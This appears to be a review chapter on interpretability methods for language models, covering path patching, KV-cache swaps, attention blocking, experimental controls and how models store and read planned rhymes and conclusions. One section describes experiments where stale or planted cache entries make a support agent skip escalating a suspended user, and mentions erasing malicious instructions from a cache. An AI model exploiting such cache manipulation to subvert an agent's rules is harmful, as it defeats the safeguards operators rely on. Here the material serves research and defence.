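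Cache entries are worth copying in both directions. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30. It answered 17, but when they changed one neuron's activation just before the answer, it picked 15. Both answers start with 1, so the visible text was the same when the model chose the second digit. Copying two layers' cache entries from the edited run into the normal one shifted the model's preference toward 5 by about 0.29 nats (units of natural log probability), and the reverse copy shifted it toward 7 by about as much. Only the reverse copy changed the answer, because the edited run was just 0.03 nats from a tie, while the normal run was 0.39 nats from one. Someone counting changed answers would have wrongly concluded that the entries mattered in only one direction.

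### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching lets a change spread through all later computation, so if patching a head changes the answer, the head may have affected the output directly or by changing what later heads did. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate these cases.

They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test the route from a head $h$ to a receiver $r$, which can be another head's query, key or value, or the end of the residual stream, they proceeded as follows:

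1. Run the model on the original sentence $x_{\text{orig}}$ and on a version $x_{\text{new}}$ with three unrelated names, and save all activations.
2. Prepare another run on $x_{\text{orig}}$. Give $h$ its output from $x_{\text{new}}$, and freeze every other head at its output from $x_{\text{orig}}$.
3. Run the model in this condition, letting the perceptrons recompute.
4. Save the value that the receiver would take, $r^{*} = r\big(h(x_{\text{new}}),\ h'(x_{\text{orig}}) \text{ for all } h' \neq h\big)$.
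5. Run $x_{\text{orig}}$ once more with nothing frozen, insert $r^{*}$ at the receiver, and measure the output.

Because the other heads are frozen in step 3, the change can reach $r$ only through the residual stream and the perceptrons. Wang and colleagues used this method to work backward from the output. They first found three heads that copy "Mary" to the last position, then the heads that reduce those three heads' attention to "John", and continued until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

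Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to its input. Written out in full, its output is $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input appears four times, once for each route through the network, and nothing prevents us from giving each route a different input:

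$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

To test whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ computed, change only $x_3$. If the output stays the same, that route doesn't matter for these inputs.

The method also yields a score for a whole explanation. Let $G_H$ be the output when the routes that the explanation calls important get the original input $x_r$ and all others get a different input $x_c$, and let $\delta$ measure how far apart two outputs are. Then

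$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x_r), G(x_c))]}.$$

Such tests can show that a standard account explains less than expected. Induction heads, which continue a sequence the model has seen before, are among the best understood parts of transformers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simplest standard account of them in a two-layer model. It explained 28.2% of the error that results from treating the two induction heads as irrelevant. Adding more routes to the account raised this to 48.6%.

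Ma and Rui tested whether a stored rhyme travels from the last word of a couplet's first line, through selected heads, to the line break. They took pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". In the first run, they used the "fright" line but replaced the residual stream at "fright" with the one from "fear", and saved the selected heads' outputs at the line break. In the second run, they left "fright" unchanged and inserted only those saved outputs. If the second line now rhymes with "fear", the rhyme must have come through the line break, because any head that attends directly to the last word still gets "fright". The model computes everything after the line break without further intervention, so the experiment doesn't identify the heads that read the rhyme later.

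### Choosing the layers, the readers and the starting point

Blocking an edge in a single layer usually proves little, because the information may have crossed in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They acknowledge that information can still cross in layers below the window. Widening the window reduces this leakage but makes it harder to tell where the reading happens.

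Guessing which range of layers to block is also hard. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a small model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version still followed the name 67% of the time. This fell to 16% when they blocked attention in layers 14 to 17 of 28 from the token where the model scores an option to that option's name. They had predicted in writing that the first third of the network would matter. The amount of attention per layer was a decent guide to which layers mattered, but the amount per head did not help identify the important heads.

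Replacing the cache at only one late layer can be seriously misleading. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) examines an updated version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that reuses an older version's cache. At layer 37, replacing only that layer's cache changed the layer's output by a median of 0.019. Replacing the layer's input vector, which came from earlier layers that had already read the old cache, changed the output by 0.473. By that depth, most of the difference was already in the updated model's residual stream. For the same reason, restoring the correct cache in late layers may fail to restore the answer.

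The choice of positions matters just as much. In the couplet, three different blocks test three different things.

| Positions that can't attend | To which source | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The line break | "grab it" | Working out the rhyme at the line break |
| Every word of the second line | The line break | Reading anything stored at the line break |
| "Starving" only | "grab it" | Fetching the sound directly for the last word |

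If only "starving" is blocked from attending to the line break, information about the choice could still reach "starving" through "hunger". Blocking every word in the line prevents this, but it also disturbs the writing of the whole line, so a worse rhyme might be a side effect.

An experimenter also has to decide when the block begins. If it starts at the beginning of prefill, no later position can attend to the source. If it starts only at decoding, later prompt positions have already attended to the source and may have stored copies of its information. In the simplest version of the couplet, the line break is the last token of the prompt, so no later prompt position can hold a copy. In a chat system, though, several formatting tokens usually follow the user's text, and any of them could serve as a relay position.

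Zhou and colleagues ran both versions. In one, they processed a history containing an outdated record and then masked the record. In the other, they hid the record from the start and recomputed everything after it. They kept all positions fixed, whereas deleting the text would have shifted them. On questions about the earlier facts, the models scored 20 to 41 percentage points lower with the recomputed history, so it matters when the block begins. Blocking at decoding tests whether later tokens read the source directly, while blocking from prefill tests whether they depend on it through attention at all.

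### Errors and their remedies

Any of these operations can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, where it may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences with other names, which removes information about the specific name but keeps information about the grammar. They avoided setting the output to zero because later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant.

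Noise causes similar problems. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model that switches from English to French after a certain Latin phrase. They corrupted the phrase with random noise and then restored one component at a time. They note that weak noise may leave the phrase recognizable, while strong noise may disrupt the model generally. Restoring a perceptron in the middle layers typically gave a recovery of -5% to -20%, as if these perceptrons were suppressing French. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the restored component and its corrupted surroundings. Using a donor text that differs in only one respect, such as "fear" instead of "fright", reduces such mismatches.

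Self-repair is a harder problem. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy "Mary", the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over. Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues then found the same behavior in models trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

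*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to the logit, and $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the final result. If a head used to add 4 to the score of "rabbit", and removing it lowers the score by only 1, later components made up the other 3. In Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads in the later layers were repaired in this way, though not completely.

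Some of this repair is less purposeful than the name suggests. *Copy Suppression* (2023) divides the repair in the "Mary" task among the later heads. If a head contributes $x_c$ before the copying heads are removed and $y_c$ after, its share is $(y_c - x_c)/\sum_i (y_i - x_i)$. Two heads that normally push the name's score down account for 39% of the repair, because they push it down less after the removal.

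Later layers can amplify a change as well as compensate for it. Huang and Liu compared the effect of one attention head with the combined effect of the other 31 in its layer. Each replacement contributed about 0.02 nats directly to the choice between 7 and 5, but the final effects were 0.153 and 0.034. When they held the outputs of the last two perceptrons fixed, the gap between the effects shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025.

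A knockout that changes nothing therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the source. One remedy is to block the likely substitutes as well, separately and together. Maar and colleagues did this in Gemma 3 27B with the last word of a couplet's first line and the line break. Blocking either alone did much less harm than blocking both. Khan and colleagues found that a version of Laya trained to ignore misleading names still used them. It followed the wrong name only 11% of the time, but this rose to more than half when they blocked its attention to the descriptions, which had been outweighing the names.

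The other remedy is to freeze later components, which measures only the direct effect, but the total effect may be what matters. Hanna and Ameisen amplified internal features for words like "accountant" and found that models which had wrongly written "a" became much more likely to write "an". When they froze all the other features, most of the benefit disappeared. The "accountant" features seem to work largely by activating others that favor "an", as one would hope if the model is planning, and measuring only the direct effect would have missed this.

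The last error is specific to generation. Suppose a knockout at the line break makes the model write "His hands were" instead of "His hunger was". The two runs then contain different words, and any later difference may come from those words and not from the cache. There are a few ways around this:

- Force both runs to use the same words, and compare the probability of "rabbit" at the end. The catch is that "like a starving" already suggests an animal, so the forced words may hide a real effect.
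- Choose cases where the runs agree for a while by themselves, as Huang and Liu did with the digit 1.
- Measure what the words carry. Hanna and Ameisen pushed a model toward a new rhyme and saved the line it wrote. They removed the last word from that line and from the original one, and had the model finish each of them with and without the push. The altered words did little by themselves to favor the new rhyme.

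The choice of score can also mislead. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, a record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changed it to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. Masking the old record raised the score for the new value relative to the old one by 7 to 23 nats in all eight models. But six of them gave fewer complete answers, because they lost the unit or didn't stop writing. In most of the models, both answers had become less probable, and the score rose only because the wrong one had fallen further. It is safer to report each answer's probability along with the text the model writes.

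### Controls

Removing any stretch of text may disturb a model, so the natural comparison is an unrelated stretch of the same size. Zhou and colleagues masked equally many tokens of a neutral note and reported the difference:

$$\Delta_m = m(\text{source mask}) - m(\text{control mask}), \qquad m = \log p(\text{new answer}) - \log p(\text{old answer}).$$

Khan and colleagues also blocked the same scoring tokens from attending to the question, the other options and the main text, and the names had the same influence as before. They had selected their layers on two sets of questions, so they tested those layers on two others, where the effect held up, with a drop from 75% to 19%. This test matters because a search over many layers and heads will turn up something that works by chance.

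For heads, the usual control is a random set of the same number. Ma and Rui also used a comma-control set, and neither set ever produced the donor's rhyme. The control should also change the model by a similar amount. Replacing Huang and Liu's control head had almost no effect on the answer, but it changed the layer's output only 4.4% as much as replacing the head they were studying. They concede that the head they were studying may not be special, and that replacing it may have had more effect only because the change was bigger. Ma and Rui had a better control when they patched the last word. They replaced its vector with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and almost never got the donor's rhyme.

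Two further controls check the experiment. In a self-swap, the experimenter copies a run's own entries back into it, which should change nothing, so a change in the output means there is a bug. In the other control, the experimenter swaps entries at a position that the edit couldn't have affected. Khan and colleagues got a difference of exactly 0 from self-swaps, and Huang and Liu got the same output with both controls.

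A full replacement should reproduce the donor's behavior. Huang and Liu copied every cache entry that their edit had changed and reproduced the donor run's output exactly. Kulumba and colleagues restored all the tokens of the Latin phrase and recovered about 100% of the switch to French. This control matters most when a partial replacement has no effect. If replacing the full set of entries also fails to change the answer, the copying may be broken or the positions may be wrong, so the partial result can't show that a particular layer or head doesn't matter.

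## What earlier positions write into the cache for later use

At the line break after "grab it", the model has to predict "His". Training scores each position only on its own next token, and information that the line will end in "rabbit" doesn't help predict "His". So why would the cache entry at the line break contain anything about the end of the line?

### Why training would prepare anything for later tokens

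Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two possible explanations for why earlier positions store information that later ones can use. In pre-caching, training rewards the model for computing things at one position that are useful only at later ones. In breadcrumbs, each position computes only what helps predict its own next token, and some of this also happens to help later positions. For example, representing at "carrot" that the text is about food helps predict the next word as well as "hunger" and "rabbit".

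Pre-caching is possible because training minimizes the sum of the errors at all positions. Write $\ell_j$ for the error in predicting the token after position $j$, and $\theta_i$ for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, but labeling the copies separately shows where each part of the training signal comes from:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j .$$

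The terms with $j = i$ improve a position's own prediction. Through the terms with $j > i$, an error at a later position changes what the model learns to compute at an earlier one. For example, if the model fails to predict "rabbit" at "starving", training can change what it stores at line breaks.

Wu and colleagues measured how much these terms matter by leaving them out, which they call myopic training. A myopic model still learns which earlier positions to attend to and what to copy from them, but training never changes the computation at an earlier position to help a later one. If such a model does as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching isn't needed.

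They began with an artificial task that does need it. At each position, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct output is $x_n$. If it is on, the correct output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}).$$

A two-layer model can solve this by computing $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at every position in the first layer, where it has no immediate use, and adding up ten of the stored results in the second layer when the switch is on. Ordinary training produced something like this. With the switch on 30% of the time, the error was 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the myopic one, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1.26. With the switch on only 1% of the time, the errors were 0.096 and 1.10. Here there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine, but the ordinary model still learns to compute it.

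Wu and colleagues got a different result when they trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million 64-token passages of ordinary text. The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, so lower is better.

| How the model was trained | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normally | 3.28 |
| Myopically | 3.40 |
| Without access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. Wu and colleagues conclude that small language models mostly leave breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the next token that also help at later positions. In the Pythia models, however, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

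All of these models are tiny by current standards. The loss also averages over every token, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on a choice made many words earlier, so a model could plan every rhyme it writes without changing the loss much.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. Because the weights are the same at every position, a computation the model learns for positions where it is useful may also run at positions where it isn't. A model that learns to look for rhymes just before the last word of a line might also do so at the line break, even if no later position uses the result.

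They also show why some mechanisms can't develop without pre-caching. In one of their tasks, the model sees a random sequence and must then produce the tokens that most often followed "A" in it. In the obvious solution, the first layer marks each position that comes right after an "A", and the second layer attends to the marked positions. Marking a position doesn't help the model predict the token that follows it, because that token is random, and myopic models never learned the task.

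When Rofin and colleagues trained very small models on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger gap than in GPT-2. Simple grammatical information, such as parts of speech, was about as easy to decode from the myopic models as from normally trained ones. Pre-caching seemed to matter more for information such as how far into the story a passage was. Both the models and the texts differed from those in the GPT-2 experiment, so it is unclear why the gap was larger. The result does mean that at least some small models pre-cache.

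The same paper examines a finished model, Gemma 2 2B, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the residual stream into thousands of features of which only a few are active at a time. Rofin and colleagues removed a feature $w$ at a position $i$ where it was active, and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction of each later token $j$. Their score for pre-caching is

$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

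the effect on all later predictions divided by the effect on the very next one. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the vector at a single position, and checked which features the map relied on. If the model prepares for future words mainly by pre-caching, the map should favor features with a high $Q$. The correlation was negative at every distance.

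Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and attribute look-ahead in language models to overlap in what different positions need, not to implicit planning. That seems right for typical text. But a mechanism that operates only at the ends of lines of verse would hardly affect a correlation over all features. $Q$ is also a ratio, so a feature that strongly affects both the next word and later ones has a low $Q$.

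How far ahead the stored information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in models trained on text from a formal grammar, the computation before an output was informative mainly about the next few tokens, while in models trained on path-finding it remained informative about much later ones. This makes sense because a model often can't choose the first step of a route without knowing where the route leads.

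In a case like that, the plan is a breadcrumb. The same is true of "accountant", which a model has to represent early to write "an". Pre-caching and breadcrumbs are explanations of why training produced a representation. Either could leave a planned word in the cache, so knowing which one applies doesn't show whether later tokens read that word.

### Why a word can be decodable and still go unread

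A probe that predicts "rabbit" from the vector at the line break shows that the information is present, but later tokens may not use it. If the word becomes decodable only in the last layer's output, it never enters the cache. In lower layers, the key and value matrices may discard the part of the vector that the probe uses, or no head may attend to that position when the word is needed. The later token may also get the same information from somewhere else.

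Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, compared what a probe can decode with what a model can use. They gave models logs of short events, for example that register S is online and, later, that register M mirrors S. After the model had processed the whole log, they removed the first event's cache entries, kept the second's, and asked for the state of M, which no remaining text gave. They repeated the test with S offline. Qwen3-8B's answer differed between the two versions in 99 scorable pairs of logs, and in all 99 it matched the removed event.

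The second event is therefore a relay position, or a short run of them, where the model read the state of S and stored it, so it could use it later without the source.

Whether Qwen3-8B could use the stored state depended strongly on the wording of the relay event. After "the alert flag was made consistent with the check result", it gave the correct state 94% of the time without the source. After "the alert flag was written from the check result", it was right 52% of the time, which is about chance. It interpreted both sentences correctly when the source was available.

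The cache entries themselves hardly differed in content. In a further test, Cai and Cai gave each log two sources with opposite states, and the relay event named one of them at random. A linear probe on the relay's cached values identified the named source's state 99 to 100% of the time, for all sixteen wordings and in four models. Just before the relay event, when both states had appeared but the name had not, the probe was right at most 63% of the time. The models' own answers were right between 39% and 98% of the time.

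The gap was wider when the stored content had more possible values:

| What the removed source contained | Model's answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One of two states | 93% | 50% |
| One of four | 22% | 25% |
| One of eight | 16% | 12.5% |
| A three-digit number | 0% | 0.1% |

Probes still recovered the two-, four- and eight-way content almost perfectly. They did equally well on the cache entry of an unrelated later event, so a successful probe doesn't show which position matters either.

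This result means that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what later tokens can retrieve. It doesn't rule out that models can retrieve a planned rhyme from a cache entry, even though a rhyme is one word out of many thousands. In ordinary use, the source is still in the cache and the model can read it directly, so training gave these models little reason to learn to recover arbitrary values from a relay alone.

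### Conclusions that the model stores while processing a prompt

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence that later tokens rely on stored results. Li started from a practical case in which a company uses the same long instructions for many requests and keeps their cache to save time. If a single detail changes, the repair that takes the least computation is to recompute only the cache entry for that detail. After this repair, the models behaved as if the detail had not changed.

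In the worked example, the model is a customer-support agent. A field near the top of its prompt gives the user's role as "verified_admin". A rule then states that the agent should carry out a verified admin's requests normally but must pass a "suspended_user" case to a human. Thirty unrelated rules follow, then a list of tools, a request for a $40 refund, and an instruction to reply with one tool call. The whole prompt has about 958 tokens, and the field's value takes up two of them.

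Li changed the role to "suspended_user" and compared four versions of the cache on a recovery scale, where 0 means the old decision and 1 means the new one.

| Version of the cache | The field's own entry | Entries after the field | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Old | Old | 0, by definition |
| Field only | New | Old | Close to 0 |
| Everything from the field on | New | New | 1.0 |
| Clean run | New | New | 1, by definition |

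When only the field was refreshed, recovery was -0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.005 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.137 in Mistral-7B. Recomputing everything from the field on, the full-replacement control, gave 1.0. The near-zero recovery is surprising because the correct role is in the cache and the decision token can attend to it, yet it has almost no effect on the decision.

Li tested whether later positions simply hold copies of the old role by keeping the role the same and changing one word in the rule, so that the rule required escalation for the other role. This change flips the correct decision. Copying the entries after the changed word from one run to the other carried over the whole decision, with recoveries between 0.998 and 1.009 in three models. Copying only the changed word's entry had an effect of less than 0.01.

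This rules out copies of the field, but the transplanted entries come after the changed word in the rule and could hold copies of that word. Two other results make it less likely that copying explains everything. Li's linear probe could read the decision from a later punctuation or formatting token, about a third of the way up the layers. The correct decision depends on whether the role matches the word in the rule, and a linear probe can't work out a match from separate copies of the two. Li also averaged the difference between the two conclusions over both roles, which cancels out anything specific to one role or one version of the rule. Adding the resulting direction at one position in Llama-3.1-8B gave a recovery of 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. Replacing the entire vector there gave only about two and a half times as much recovery. At least part of what later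 tokens read is therefore the conclusion itself.

The conclusion is concentrated in a few positions. Li ranked the positions after the field by how much replacing each one alone affected the decision. Replacing the top eight together gave a recovery of 0.74 to 0.79 in two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, while replacing eight random positions gave at most 0.035. In the worked example, the most important positions were the punctuation at the end of the rule and the tokens of the final instruction. The contrast was weaker in Gemma-2 and Mistral, where Li used a different version of the task. The top eight gave about 0.95 and eight random positions gave about 0.5, so the information was apparently spread more widely in those models.

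Li also planted false conclusions in the cache. The prompt and the field's entry still implied one decision, but the later entries came from a run with the opposite decision. The planted entries determined the model's decision almost completely, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02.

As the depth rule requires, the model writes the conclusion in lower layers than those where it reads it. The conclusion became decodable at the relay positions at 31 to 39% of the model's depth, while the answer at the decision token settled at 73 to 77%. Li traced the reading to a few heads in late layers, which attend from the decision token to the relay positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the output of the strongest head gave a recovery of 0.19, replacing the top five gave 0.59, and replacing the top twelve gave 0.78. Replacing twelve random heads had almost no effect. In the other three model families, replacing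 the top twelve gave a recovery between 0.72 and 0.82.

Writing is much more spread out than reading. Many attention heads and perceptrons in the middle layers contribute to it at many positions, and the strongest writing heads at any single position had a recovery of only 0.08 to 0.28. Finding where the model draws the conclusion is therefore harder than finding where it reads it.

These experiments include another case of information that can be decoded but is not sufficient to control the decision. One sparse autoencoder feature separated the two conclusions perfectly, but setting it to its opposite value had almost no effect on the decision. Reaching a recovery of 0.54 required changing the top 30 features together.

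Li puts the field's own share of the decision at under 1%, but this doesn't hold everywhere. When the question only asked for the field's value, or something close to it, refreshing the field alone gave a recovery of 0.25 to 0.63, presumably because the model could copy the answer from there. In a test with Llama-3.1-70B, where the field was part of a longer record about a user, refreshing it alone gave 0.55. The remaining positions also matter more than Li suggests, since replacing everything after the field except the relay positions still moved the decision by 0.18 to 0.32.

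Cai and Cai found another limit. They looked for conclusions as well as copied values. When they removed a conclusion's source and then asked for the conclusion, the models did no better than chance. Adding an event that told the model to work out the verdict raised accuracy from 54% to 70%. The two papers are probably compatible. Li's prompt contains the rule, the request and the instruction to decide, so this information is available while the model is still computing many of the relay entries. Cai and Cai asked their question only afterward. Models may store conclusions mostly when the text so far makes clear that they will need them. A rhyming couplet meets that condition because the text up to the line break already indicates that the next line has to rhyme.

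Still, none of this is planning, because the model draws its conclusion from a rule and a fact in the prompt, and the decision is the first thing it writes. Li likewise describes the stored content as backward-looking, in contrast to the planned rhymes that Lindsey and colleagues found at line breaks. In both cases, one position computes a result that a later position reads.

### Re-reading in written reasoning

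After a repair that refreshed only the field's entry in the cache, Qwen3-8B always reached the correct decision if it wrote out a chain of thought before answering, and never did otherwise.

While reasoning, the model writes tokens about the user's role, and the attention heads at those tokens attend to the field itself, which now holds the new value. The model applies the rule again, recomputing the conclusion from the visible tokens, and writes down the result before it has to decide. The stale conclusion is still in the cache, but the decision no longer depends only on it because the model can also use the conclusion it wrote.

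In one recorded example, a clean run used 249 tokens of reasoning and passed the case to a human. With the stale cache, the model used 269 tokens and looked up the order as if the user were still an admin. With only the role field refreshed, it made the right decision but needed 926 tokens. The contradiction between the new role and the old conclusion may explain the longer reasoning, but one example can't show that it does.

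The model could also recover without written reasoning if Li ended the prompt with a line stating the new role and that it overrides any earlier value. This line comes after the stale entries and gives the decision token new entries to attend to. A more forceful version, which told the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate, worked less well. The probability of the correct decision was 0.81 with that version, compared with about 1.0 for a plain statement of the new value.

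Written reasoning complicates experiments on plans. If a model lists candidate rhymes before it starts the poem, altering the cache at the line break may change nothing, because the model can still attend to "rabbit" in the list. The experiment would provide little evidence about whether the same model stores plans when it has to write the poem directly.

### Why blocking the source late can miss its influence

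The field-only result suggests that the decision would barely change if an experimenter let a model process Li's prompt and then blocked the decision token from attending to the role. The role determines the decision, but it has already had its effect by the time the block begins, so a small change wouldn't show that the role doesn't matter.

The same problem arises in systems that need to delete text from a cache, such as a false search result or a malicious instruction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, distinguish two routes by which deleted text can still affect a model. Later tokens can attend to the text's own entries, or to other entries that the model computed while the text was present. Removing only the text's own entries leaves the second route open and can fail completely. Exact deletion requires recomputing all the entries that come after the deleted text.

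Zhou and colleagues found a gap of 20 to 41 points between blocking late and blocking from the start, which shows how much information can take the second route. They used 600 short histories with questions that require combining two to four facts. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then changes the creator to Stanton. When asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records, the model should answer Dark Horse Comics.

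Zhou and colleagues masked the old record naming Mignola as the creator. Both companies were still visible, but nothing in the visible text connected Abe Sapien to Dark Horse Comics. In one condition they masked the record after the later entries had been computed, and in another they recomputed those entries with the record hidden. In a third, they left the later entries unchanged but closed the gap where the record had been, to check whether changes in position were responsible. The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions about the earlier facts.

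| Model | Nothing masked | Masked afterward | Masked, later entries recomputed | Masked, gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88% | 74% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 82% | 45% | 82% |

Masking the record afterward lowered accuracy by only 6 to 15 points, and closing the gap made almost no further difference. In all three models, roughly three quarters of the total loss appeared only when the later entries changed. This division between the two routes is approximate, because either may be able to make up for the loss of the other. Masking the record afterward would, by itself, have suggested that the models hardly depended on it.

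Many of the old facts are true, so the models might have learned some of the answers in training. Zhou and colleagues checked the questions that each model got wrong without any history, and keeping the later entries still helped on those.

Old information in later entries can also reduce accuracy. On questions about the current facts, recomputing the entries raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 84% to 96% and Qwen3-4B's from 86% to 94%. The entries had apparently kept some of the outdated connection, much as the stale entries in Li's prompt kept the outdated decision. These experiments don't show whether the later entries held conclusions or copies of the old record, because a late mask would remove neither.

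When a model can still answer without the cache entries for a source, the answer's presence elsewhere in the text is often a simpler explanation. Cai and Cai examined 247 runs in which Qwen3-8B answered questions with a search tool, and removed the cache entries for the search result in which the answer first appeared. The model could still produce the correct answer in 242 runs, but in 232 of these the answer also appeared as ordinary text elsewhere, often because the model had written it down. In long conversations between people, once Cai and Cai had withheld every turn that stated the answer, the cache entries of related turns helped no more than the same turns processed on their own.

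A late knockout is therefore hard to interpret unless it also covers the relay positions and any copies in the text. Relay positions can be hard to find, partly because they don't always pass their contents on. When Cai and Cai added a third event to their logs, stating that register T mirrors M, Gemma-4-12B could report the state of T as long as the entry for "M mirrors S" remained. With only the new event's entry, it almost never could. The third event apparently served mainly to direct attention back to the second, so blocking the third would have had a quite different effect from blocking the second.

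A couplet has far fewer positions that the model could be reading from than a prompt of 958 tokens. At a late token, the model could be reading from the rhyming word, the line break, any formatting tokens after the break, or the words of the second line that it has already written.

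## Which positions a planned rhyme is read from

Claude 3.5 Haiku reads its planned word from the line break. Most of the open models tested seem to read the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and two Gemma models use both positions.

A line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information stored there must have come from the first line through attention. Results at the last word are harder to interpret, because rhyme information there may reflect the word's own sound rather than a plan.

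### "Rabbit" at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable stand-in for the model by training a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's perceptrons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as a word or a sound. The researchers then worked backward from the output "rabbit" to find the features that had raised its score, and drew the result as an attribution graph, a diagram of features and their effects on one another.

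In the graph for the carrot couplet, features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for the rhyme sound. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The line-break features then support features at the end of the second line that raise the score of "rabbit".

The graph treats the attention weights as constants, fixed at whatever values the model used on this text. If a feature at source position $s$ has activation $a$ and writes in direction $d$, then a head at reading position $t$ passes on

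$$a\,\alpha_{t,s}\,W_O W_V\, d,$$

leaving out rescaling. With $\alpha_{t,s}$ fixed, this is easy to compute and to add up over heads. The graph can therefore show what the line break contributes to the last word, but it can't show why a head attended to the line break at all. That depends on queries and keys, which the method leaves out.

An attribution graph describes a stand-in model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. At one position at a time, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature taken from a different poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

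The "rabbit" features at the line break also influenced the word "like", halfway through the line. They supported features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Injecting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems made the model end its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line makes sense but no longer rhymes, so later tokens can evidently read a particular word from the line break, not only a sound.

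The 70% figure measures how reliably the model follows a planned word that researchers inserted, so it doesn't show how often the model plans a word on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

Maar and colleagues point out that the study of Claude didn't analyze the activations at the last word of the first line. The study's test at each position included that word, but only with features for "rabbit", "habit" and "green", so it couldn't show whether later tokens also read the sound of "grab it" from that position.

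### The last word and the line break in open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler method. They took ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ain", and 85 first lines for each. To push a model from family $A$ to family $B$, they averaged the residual stream at one position $i$ and one layer $\ell$ over each family's lines, and computed a steering vector:

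$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_i^{\ell}(B) - \bar{x}_i^{\ell}(A)\big).$$

They added this vector at a single token of a new first line from family $A$ and let the model write the second line.

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, usually in the lower layers. The models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, except for those that were weakest at rhyming. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In those two models it worked in middle layers and was slightly less effective than steering at the last word.

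This comparison may be misleading because the same multiplier can steer different models with very different strength. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated part of the procedure and found that the vectors' lengths ranged from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. A steering vector might therefore fail at the line break only because it was too weak.

Ma and Rui avoided this problem by replacing the residual stream with the one from a donor line, which leaves no strength to choose. They used pairs of first lines, such as those ending in "fright" and "fear", and made the replacement at one position across all layers. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the donor's last word, for the two largest models they tested in each family.

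| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
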